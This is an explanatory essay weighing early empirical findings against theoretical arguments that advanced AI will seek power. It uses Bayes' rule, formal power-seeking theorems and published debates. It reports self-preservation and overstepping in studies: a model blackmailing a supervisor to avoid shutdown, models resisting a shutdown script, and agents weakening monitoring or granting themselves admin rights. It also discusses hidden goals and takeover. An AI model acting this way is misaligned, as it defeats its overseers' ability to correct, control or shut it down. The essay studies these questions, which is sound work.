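# How Much Weight Early Evidence Should Get Against Theoretical Arguments for AI Risk

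## The question, and how one finding changes a belief

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be dangerous are based on general reasoning about agents that pursue goals, not on anything an AI system has done. Their conclusion is that very capable systems will tend to seek power, meaning that they will act to gain or keep the ability to achieve many possible goals, including against human wishes. The evidence so far comes from weaker systems than the ones these arguments are about. People hold many millions of conversations with AI models every day, and little in the published record of that use looks like power-seeking. Some laboratory tests have produced behaviour that looks more like it. People who accept the arguments and people who doubt them disagree about how much either kind of evidence should change anyone's beliefs.

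Similar disagreements have come up in other sciences, so it is useful to define terms that apply beyond AI. A theoretical argument supports a prediction with a mechanism or general principle rather than with observed instances of the predicted event. Early findings are the first few observations that bear on a theory. For AI, these are results about present models.

### The argument and the early record

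The principle behind the AI argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. In a standard version of the claim, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can do more for that goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to stay running even if it places no value on its own survival. Formal work on idealised decision-makers, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines, has turned parts of this reasoning into theorems.

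The companies that run present models have the best view of how they behave in ordinary use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, lists nineteen kinds of failure that the company tracks in ChatGPT, with rates it estimates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. The list includes fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false reports of finished work, but not power-seeking. This is only weak evidence that power-seeking is absent, since the company would not count a failure it wasn't looking for, though a common and alarming failure would probably have its own category by now.

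*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study with "disempowerment" in its title, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. Disempowerment here means harm to the user's own judgement, as when a chatbot confirms someone's belief that others are persecuting them. A system can do that without seeking anything for itself, so the study did not measure the disempowerment that theoretical arguments for AI risk describe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes somewhat closer. It covers 8,600 real transcripts, and in just under 2% of the sessions from a public dataset, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission.

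Laboratory tests have given more dramatic results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes the test that drew the most attention. Researchers gave fictional emails to Claude 4, which could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another experiment Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models math problems and told them partway through that the next step would run a script to switch them off. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

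Tests with more ordinary tasks find much less. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine and watched for actions beyond what each job needed. A model told to create an account with read-only access to some logs might also grant itself full administrator rights. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to 5.6% across models. The researchers think confusion explains part of the highest figure, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often took a visible list of later tasks as permission to start on them. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found forbidden or suspect shortcuts, such as tampering with shutdown controls, in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%). The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the models could not complete the task any other way. The models' behavior evidently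 depends on how useful a shortcut is, but the researchers do not infer a strategic plan against human interests.

### Every forecast needs an assumption

Observing that present models mostly behave well is different from forecasting that much more capable models will, and nobody has observed the link between the two. The disagreement is therefore not simply between theory and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI threatens human survival, argues in a dialogue on the forum LessWrong that any step from past observations to a future one needs a theory, even if the theory is only that things will go on as before. The villain in the dialogue sells a Ponzi scheme by citing its past returns.

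Sometimes that theory is very good. Physicists have measured the mass of the electron for a century and got the same answer, so it is sensible to expect the same answer next year. A forecast becomes less reliable when it goes beyond the conditions under which people have seen the pattern hold. For AI, those conditions include how capable the model is, how long it works without supervision, what tools it has, and whether it stands to gain anything by misbehaving.

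Sheahan and Carroll's study shows, on a small scale, how predictions can become less accurate outside the regime that produced the evidence. They took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and used the failures in those replies to predict failure rates in current ChatGPT use. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is rather good for chats two or three years old. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The old chats contained hardly any such work. Azarm and colleagues similarly worry that their own benchmark, with ten tasks of at most 25 turns each, may be too limited for instrumental convergence to appear. Laboratory conditions are also a regime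 of their own. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) concedes that testing before release is limited because some failures appear only across the full range of real use.

People can disagree about where a regime ends. Yudkowsky gives the example of a heckler who objects that every measurement of the electron's mass was made before 2025 and so is no evidence about later years. Physicists would ignore him, because nothing they know about electrons suggests that the date matters. Yudkowsky writes, "There is no non-theory-laden notion of a 'context'." This seems right, and it applies to his own side too. Someone who sets aside every reassuring result because future systems will be different should explain which difference matters and why it would reverse the result.

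### Bayes' rule, with numbers

Probability theory has a rule for how much a finding should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Write $T$ for the theory and $E$ for the finding. Bayes' rule is then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The left side is the odds on the theory after the finding, and the first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the finding if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. Discriminating evidence has a ratio far from 1, so it favours one theory over its rival. The quantity and vividness of the data affect the result only through this ratio.

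Suppose someone gives the power-seeking theory a 20% chance of being true, then learns that today's models behave well. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If the theory is false, good behaviour was nearly certain, say 99%. If the theory is true, the probability of good behaviour today depends on when the theory predicts bad behaviour will start.

In a late version, trouble appears only at higher capability. Bostrom's paper points towards this version, since he holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, which implies that a weaker one may miss them. Yudkowsky describes it more fully, in stages. The first models are too limited for the question to arise, later ones are clever enough to hide their goals, and the last ones act because they calculate that they will win. If this version is right, good behaviour today has a probability of perhaps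 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, which takes the odds from 0.25 to 0.227 and belief from 20% to 18.5%. In an early version, the tendency should already be visible in any system that can plan and act over a few dozen steps, and good behaviour today has a probability of only 0.3.

| Version of the theory | Probability of good behaviour today | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
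|---|---|---|---|
| Late: trouble only at higher capability | 0.9 | 0.91 | 18.5% |
| Early: trouble already at present capability | 0.3 | 0.30 | 7.0% |
| Even split between the two | 0.6 | 0.61 | 13.2% |

The last row is probably closest to how people hold the theory, since few have committed to a date or a capability level. Someone who splits the 20% evenly starts with 10% on each version. After the finding, the early version has 3.3% and the late version 9.9%. Almost all of the loss is in the early version, which implies something about the present, and the late version's share of the belief in the theory rises from half to three quarters.

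So a believer who answers "but the danger comes later" can justifiably keep most of the late version, but not the full 20%. What remains is also harder to test, because more findings of the same kind would barely change it. A million more conversations with the same models would not justify applying the 0.9 ratio a million times, because the 0.9 mostly reflects doubt about whether today's models are below the threshold for trouble, and every conversation bears on that same doubt.

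The same numbers show what the opposite finding would have done. Clear misbehaviour had a probability of 0.4 under the evenly split theory and 0.01 otherwise, a ratio of 40, which would have raised belief to about 91%. Weight the two possible results by how probable each was in advance and they average back to 20%, as they must. Anyone who would count misbehaviour as support has to count good behaviour as at least some loss. (The 0.01 is doing a lot of work here. If models misbehave in tests for reasons unrelated to the theory, the ratio shrinks quickly.)

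A puzzle from psychology has the same structure. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked people to imagine searching for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with each of eight drawers equally likely. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the chance that the letter is in the desk after $n$ empty drawers as $(8-n)/(10-n)$, which falls to two thirds after four drawers and one third after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to one in six after four drawers and one in three after seven.

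If the drawers stand for levels of AI capability, someone can consistently grow more doubtful of the theory with each uneventful generation of models and also more nervous about the next one. The analogy is loose, because nobody knows how many drawers there are or how evenly to spread the probability among them, and a system that conceals its goals would make a full drawer look empty.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay in the same online debate, draws a stronger conclusion from the same rule. It puts the likelihood ratio between theories of doom and theories of safety at about 1, because both fit the uneventful history of AI equally well, and concludes that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting beliefs in place. That follows for a version of the doom theory that puts the catastrophe so late that it predicts nothing beforehand, but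 not for the mixture of versions that most people hold, as the table shows. The essay also contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact without having watched one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. This suggests that the useful findings for AI would be ones that bear on the mechanism of power-seeking, whether or not a catastrophe has happened.

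### Two ways to go wrong

Someone who relies on early findings risks trusting a pattern that will not last. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an example from machine learning called grokking. On certain small mathematical datasets, neural networks trained for 1,000 steps answer every training question correctly but almost no new ones. After around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new questions suddenly climbs, and by a million steps it is nearly perfect. An observer who stopped at 1,000 steps and expected the networks to keep failing on new questions would have been wrong, even though the data was clean.

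Someone who leans on theory risks trusting an argument with a hidden flaw. Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence has at least one such gap. Staying switched on could help an agent with one of its goals without serving all its goals together. An agent that also cares about human preferences, for example, might lose more than it gains by resisting shutdown. He adds that the gap is wider when the argument is used to predict catastrophe, because a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have. A defender can add premises about what advanced systems will value and how strongly, but those premises need their own support. In the worked example, the 20% should already reflect doubts like these before any finding about models is considered.

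Bayes' rule alone can't show which error is the bigger danger, because the answer depends on the numbers put into it. Steinhardt thinks machine-learning researchers by default make predictions with 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. As a rule of thumb, he argues for a split closer to half and half, though he puts himself at 70 to 30. These figures are his own judgements, and he does not derive them from a record of which approach has forecast better.

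Other sciences have such a record, at least in pieces. In atmospheric science, economics and medicine, early data have sometimes seemed to contradict well-supported theories or have shown something the theories missed, and in many of these cases we now know which side was right. The most useful things to look for in these cases are signs that a careful observer could have used to decide which side to trust before the answer was known. Counting how often each side was right would tell us little, because the cases are few and people remember the surprising ones.

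## What the theory of power-seeking AI predicts, and about which systems

The worked example assumed a probability of good behaviour if the power-seeking theory is true. To estimate that probability better, we need a statement of what the theory predicts and for which systems. Its proponents have made several such statements, some much stronger than others, but nearly all depend on four premises: capable AI systems will have goals, power is useful for many goals, the systems' goals will differ from ours, and the systems will be able to get power.

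### The four premises

In an early version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his prediction is about what happens by default. Developers train present models to behave well, so their good behavior after this training does not directly test the default.

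Advanced AI systems might not have goals at all. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has little resembling a goal in the outside world. But Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that people can embed the same language model in a program that makes plans, carries them out and adjusts to the results. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give the main reason to expect more systems like this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. Systems that pursue goals competently are useful for complicated work, so designers have a reason to build them, and training on such work might produce goal pursuit even if nobody intended it. The survey also reports Eric Drexler's opposing view that people could and should build advanced AI that has no goals in this sense.

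Power can help an agent achieve many different goals. A system that proves theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. Bostrom adds that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals, since a future self with different goals would stop working towards them. But an agent whose goal is to do nothing gains little from money, and an agent might do well to change its own goals if this led others to trust it to keep a bargain. The case for self-improvement, another commonly listed subgoal, is more doubtful. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI may see self-improvement as a risk because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

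Bostrom supports the premise that the systems' goals will differ from ours by arguing for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis implies that we can't count on intelligence alone to give a system good values. But it doesn't establish how likely a system is to have bad values when its builders want it to have good ones.

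That probability depends on how training works, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways it can go wrong. First, designers can reward the wrong thing. One system was rewarded for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, the reward can be right, but the system can learn a goal that only suits the training conditions. A system that learned to collect shields in a game with monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

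AI systems could gain power without any one of them being exceptionally intelligent. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable AIs could gain influence by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example if an army let AI control its drones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe into six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Bales and colleagues report his estimate that an AI catastrophe by 2070 is more than 10% likely. The conclusion depends on all six premises, so someone can be sure that power is useful for most goals and still think catastrophe improbable.

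### A theorem about keeping options open

Mathematicians and computer scientists have had the most success with the premise that power is useful for many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

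Suppose an agent plays a game with two opening moves. One ends the game immediately in outcome A. The other leads to a choice between outcomes B, C and D. The agent stays permanently in the outcome it reaches and cares only about that outcome. We know nothing about what the agent values, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. The optimal policy ends the game immediately only if A is best, which happens one time in four, so it keeps its options open three times in four. If the second move led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the optimal policy would keep its options open 99 times in 100.

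Having options helps this agent only as a means to the outcome it values, because that outcome is more likely to be one of three than to be the fourth.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent can do from that state on average, across many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

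Here $R$ is a reward function, representing a goal, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the values in the game are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the state after the game-ending move has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state with three options has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

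The theorem does not need random values. Any four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value lands on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like outcome A, so the optimal policy avoids it for most reward functions.

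This isn't true by definition, because the same paper describes a small environment in which the move that leads to more power than its alternative is better for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the four-outcome game, "three times in four" is a share of possible goals. Training would have to pick goals at random for that share to equal the probability that a real system seeks power.

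Turner later became much more critical of how people might use the result. In May 2023 he added a note to his informal explanation of it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want.) He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and a network that earned a lot of reward need not end up with reward as its goal.

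Turner adds in the note that follow-up work moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. That work, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), replaces optimality with retargetability, meaning that changing the settings of a decision procedure can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, where a player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. If some setting of the player's values leads it to the ghost, swapping the values of death and the cherry sends it to the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple sends it to the apple. Every setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. The result doesn't apply to a player that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that player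 is not retargetable.

In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, this depends on how good the training is. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't send it anywhere else. A learner that can explore a few more rooms will stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and they conclude that trained agents will tend to seek power once training methods become good enough.

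This is probably the best formal reply that defenders have, and it affects how to interpret the early evidence. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that the agents of the day were harmless because they could not learn such complicated sequences of actions. If so, agents should become less harmless as they become more competent. Newer models have interfered with a shutdown script in at least one simple test, so incompetence explains less of their good behaviour than it once did. The reply still gives no reason to think that training chooses evenly among settings. Turner and Tadepalli also describe part of the step from their results to real agents as speculation, and say the results are not concerning if an AI's aims match human interests.

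### How much power the argument needs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the same name:

- **Goal Realization:** power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

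Goal Realization is about goals and predicts no behaviour by itself. Goal Pursuit is the weak version of the power-seeking theory, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the strong version. Thorstad compares the three claims with human behaviour, noting that many people want more money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strong version, and he argues that none of the leading defences establishes it.

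One of these defences starts from the ways training can go wrong. Thorstad grants that training will produce some bad goals, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has a bad goal in this sense. The strong version requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it outweighs the harm. He thinks the known failures, many of them in very simple systems, are far less extreme than that. He also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run medical trials. Asked whether it would consider this, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

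The exchange is good evidence that the model understands an instruction roughly as a person would, which counts against older stories of a machine that takes every wish literally. It is weaker evidence about the model's motivation. Bostrom holds that a system can understand what people value without caring about it, and a defender of the strong version can say that this is the real worry. Models' behavior when they act over many steps is more direct evidence of motivation than their answers to questions.

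The other main defence is the theorem, to which Thorstad has several objections. The simplest is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. In the theorem, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

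He also attacks counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If ten such states replaced outcome A in the four-outcome game, then by the same reasoning the optimal policy would go to Dreamland ten times in thirteen. If that prediction is right, designers can easily fix the danger. If it's wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what such an agent would do.

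The count depends on how a modeller divides up the states, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. This objection is weaker against the informal idea behind the theorem, since an agent with a goal in the outside world can't pursue it while switched off.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals may not be realistic possibilities. Someone might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is conceivable, but it isn't just luck that the helper didn't turn out that way. Similarly, training makes some goals much more likely than others, even if imperfectly.

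These objections show that the strong version lacks a proof, but they don't show that it is false. Defenders can fairly reply that they never needed a proof. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility, and Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the theorem doesn't supply a figure like 50%, so defenders who give one have to base it on claims about training.

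### Why the opportunity matters

Tarsney responds to earlier criticism from Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, by rebuilding part of the theory on more general assumptions. His agents can have any goals, and they choose whatever has the highest expected value by the standard of those goals. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything a second position allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

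Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but he thinks they are still informative because they imply that agents will give up other things they value to gain power. The results also apply to survival and gathering information, under some idealising assumptions.

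Real options are rarely so easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that when we know almost nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of options by power can predict their choices. Suppose there are again four outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster, which it values at 0 and everything else at 1, expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that wants only one prize, which it values at 1 and everything else at 0, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would prefer.

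This problem matters much less for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try. It predicts relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where no one has a realistic chance of total control and trying for it is dangerous.

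Present models have little chance of gaining control, so Tarsney's result gives a principled reason to expect that their good behaviour reveals little about what a system with a real chance would do. Anyone who defends the theory this way should also accept that it does not strongly predict misbehaviour in present models.

Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, so the danger still depends on the premise that AI systems' goals will differ from ours. Tarsney does not defend that premise, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

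### Predictions for three kinds of system

The weak and strong versions of the theory differ in how much power they predict agents will seek, and the early and late versions differ in when they predict power-seeking will start. Someone can combine them, for example by expecting small grabs for power now and catastrophic ones only much later.

The late version has two different explanations for why present models rarely seek power. If they lack the skill, as Turner and Tadepalli thought in 2022, power-seeking should become more common as models become more competent, even in small tasks. If they lack the opportunity, as Tarsney's result suggests, it could stay rare until a system has a real chance of success. A flat trend across several generations of models would count against the first explanation but hardly weaken the second.

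None of these writers gives rates or dates, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their premises. The late version is testable only if its proponents name the threshold in advance. When none of them does, critics have some reason to call the theory unfalsifiable.

| Version | Chatbot that only answers questions | Present-day agent | System able to overpower its makers | What would count against it |
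|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: agents seek some power | Almost nothing, since a reply offers little power to gain | Extra access or resistance to interruption, when this is useful and cheap | It keeps and widens its options, though not necessarily at human expense | Capable agents with many different goals regularly pass up power that is useful, cheap and safe to take |
| Strong: agents seek enough power to disempower humanity | Nothing | Nothing definite, since that much power is out of reach | It tries to take permanent control | Systems with a real chance of control leave it alone, or training reliably produces goals that outweigh the gains from taking it |
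| Early: the tendency is already visible | Little, unless it can plan and act over many steps | Power-seeking in ordinary work as well as in tests | The same tendency, with more skill | Present agents have the skill and a reason to seek power, and almost never do |
| Late: the tendency appears past some threshold | Good behaviour | Mostly good behaviour, with more lapses over time if skill is the obstacle | Power-seeking begins once skill or opportunity is sufficient | Good behaviour continues well past a threshold that someone named beforehand |

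## Do well-behaved models count against the theory?

Present models mostly follow instructions and seem to understand what people want. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think this should count heavily against predictions that AI will kill everyone. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of bringing that outcome closer. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. As the essay summarises it, the book's central claim is that AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill us as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

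### The demand for testable predictions

Companies already use the training methods in question, so Barnett and colleagues think the claim should imply something about the models those methods have produced. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence before accepting the claim. But they hold that a theory of current training is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems.

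They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never covered, and that developers keep giving models new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch a model plotting to kill everyone. (The essay gives no figures, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of ordinary use contain no such case.) They add that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw the rise of language models nor predicted that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. Once the evidence was in, the two said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

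Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". Many goals could make a system act friendly, and they argue that most of them would turn out badly in a powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but we dismiss the idea of a poisoning plot unless we have specific evidence for it.

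### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

In 2024, Yudkowsky published an example that points the other way. In his dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, everyone who withdrew their money from Bernie Bankman's fund after two years got back 144% of what they put in, a gain of 20% a year. An honest operator with brilliant investments would have paid them, but so would a swindler using new investors' money, because the payments attract more investors. The likelihood ratio between honesty and fraud is therefore close to 1, so the payments should barely change an observer's estimate of whether the fund is honest.

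Both examples seem right about their own case, but they start from different odds. People bring food to work all the time and almost never poison it, and we know from our own lives why they do it. Very few people can earn 20% every year, and many swindlers have promised it. Yudkowsky notes that such schemes often begin with a fairly honest plan that fails, so fraud doesn't require an exotic character either. The unbroken record may even count slightly against Bankman, because an honest investor would probably have had a bad year by now. So we can reasonably suspect a hidden motive when we have independent reasons to think such motives are common in similar cases, and when the motive would produce the good behaviour we see.

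Some readers objected that this independent knowledge is itself empirical. Anyone could look up earlier offers of huge, steady returns and find that most were scams, without any abstract theory. That's true, but choosing to compare Bankman with other people who made such offers, rather than with his own past payments, takes some understanding of how fraud works.

AI doesn't fit either example well. We can dismiss the poisoned cookies because we know a great deal about coworkers, and we have no comparable experience of very capable AI systems. Without specific evidence, hidden motives are therefore less implausible in an AI than in a coworker. But Yudkowsky can't assume they are as likely as fraud is among people who promise 20% returns. The parable shows that good behaviour can fail to distinguish between two explanations, but not how likely the bad explanation was to begin with. For AI,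 that likelihood depends on whether training will produce goals that differ from ours.

The cookie example also makes the opposing view sound stranger than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that a model's drives might produce helpful behavior under ordinary conditions and different behavior under others, even if today's models aren't plotting anything. A closer comparison might be a salesman who is charming to customers because he earns a commission. He isn't plotting either, but his charm at work is a poor guide to how he would treat the same people if he had nothing to gain from them.

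Tarsney's point about opportunity applies here too. S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay line by line on LessWrong, notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so both sides should expect no takeover attempts yet.

The theory that models deliberately conceal their goals is easier to test. If capability grows gradually, there should be a period when models can think of taking over but can't reliably hide the thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and critics of the theory say this reasoning doesn't contain plans to take over the world. Defenders reply that models are still too poor at planning for anyone to expect such plans. Yudkowsky adds that companies train models not to talk about such things, which makes their silence hard to interpret. The absence of such plans is therefore better evidence against the theory when the developer has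 not trained the model on how its reasoning looks, and when the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky usually answers the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. Similarly, we can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can be almost certain that it will decay within the hour.

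Barnett has replied that in cases like these we have strong independent reasons to expect a particular endpoint, and that he has yet to see such reasons for AI. Strong chess programs, for example, have a long record of beating people. The atom example arguably supports him too, because physics gives the atom a 50% chance of lasting one minute and about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten. If it were still intact after ten minutes, we would have good reason to doubt the half-life. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe could similarly say how likely power-seeking is at each level of capability, without naming a date.

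Still, a theory can be true even if it is hard to test. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single flip could prove only the second person wrong, but this is no reason to believe that the coin always lands heads. But if a theory implies nothing about present models, then they can't have made it more credible, and all of a proponent's confidence has to come from the argument.

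In practice, both sides treat the theory as making predictions about current models. Barnett and colleagues write that it would "most naturally predict" plots to kill everyone. If so, the theory is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory predicts. Whether those cases look alien or human is a separate dispute, but anyone who cites them as evidence for the theory can't then dismiss ordinary good behaviour as irrelevant.

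### What the theorists had predicted

Whether it is fair to charge that friendly behaviour surprised the theorists depends partly on what they wrote years ago. The most disputed of these texts is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about any outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the device to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

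Many readers took Yudkowsky's essay as a warning that AI would follow instructions literally and miss their point. Language models usually don't do this, so the warning seemed wrong. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note he added in 2024. He writes that the essay is about how complicated human values are, which matters because someone has to get an AI to want everything those values include. He says he never meant that a superintelligence would be unable to understand them.

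Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, had already tried to settle what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, had believed. He separates three things an AI might do: *understand* human values, in the sense of being able to predict our judgements; help us *specify* them, by giving explicit, usable verdicts on which outcomes are good; and *care* about them. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle. But he argues that its researchers thought specifying and caring would both be hard, and that GPT-4 had made specifying look much easier, since it could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

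His evidence for this is fairly good. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

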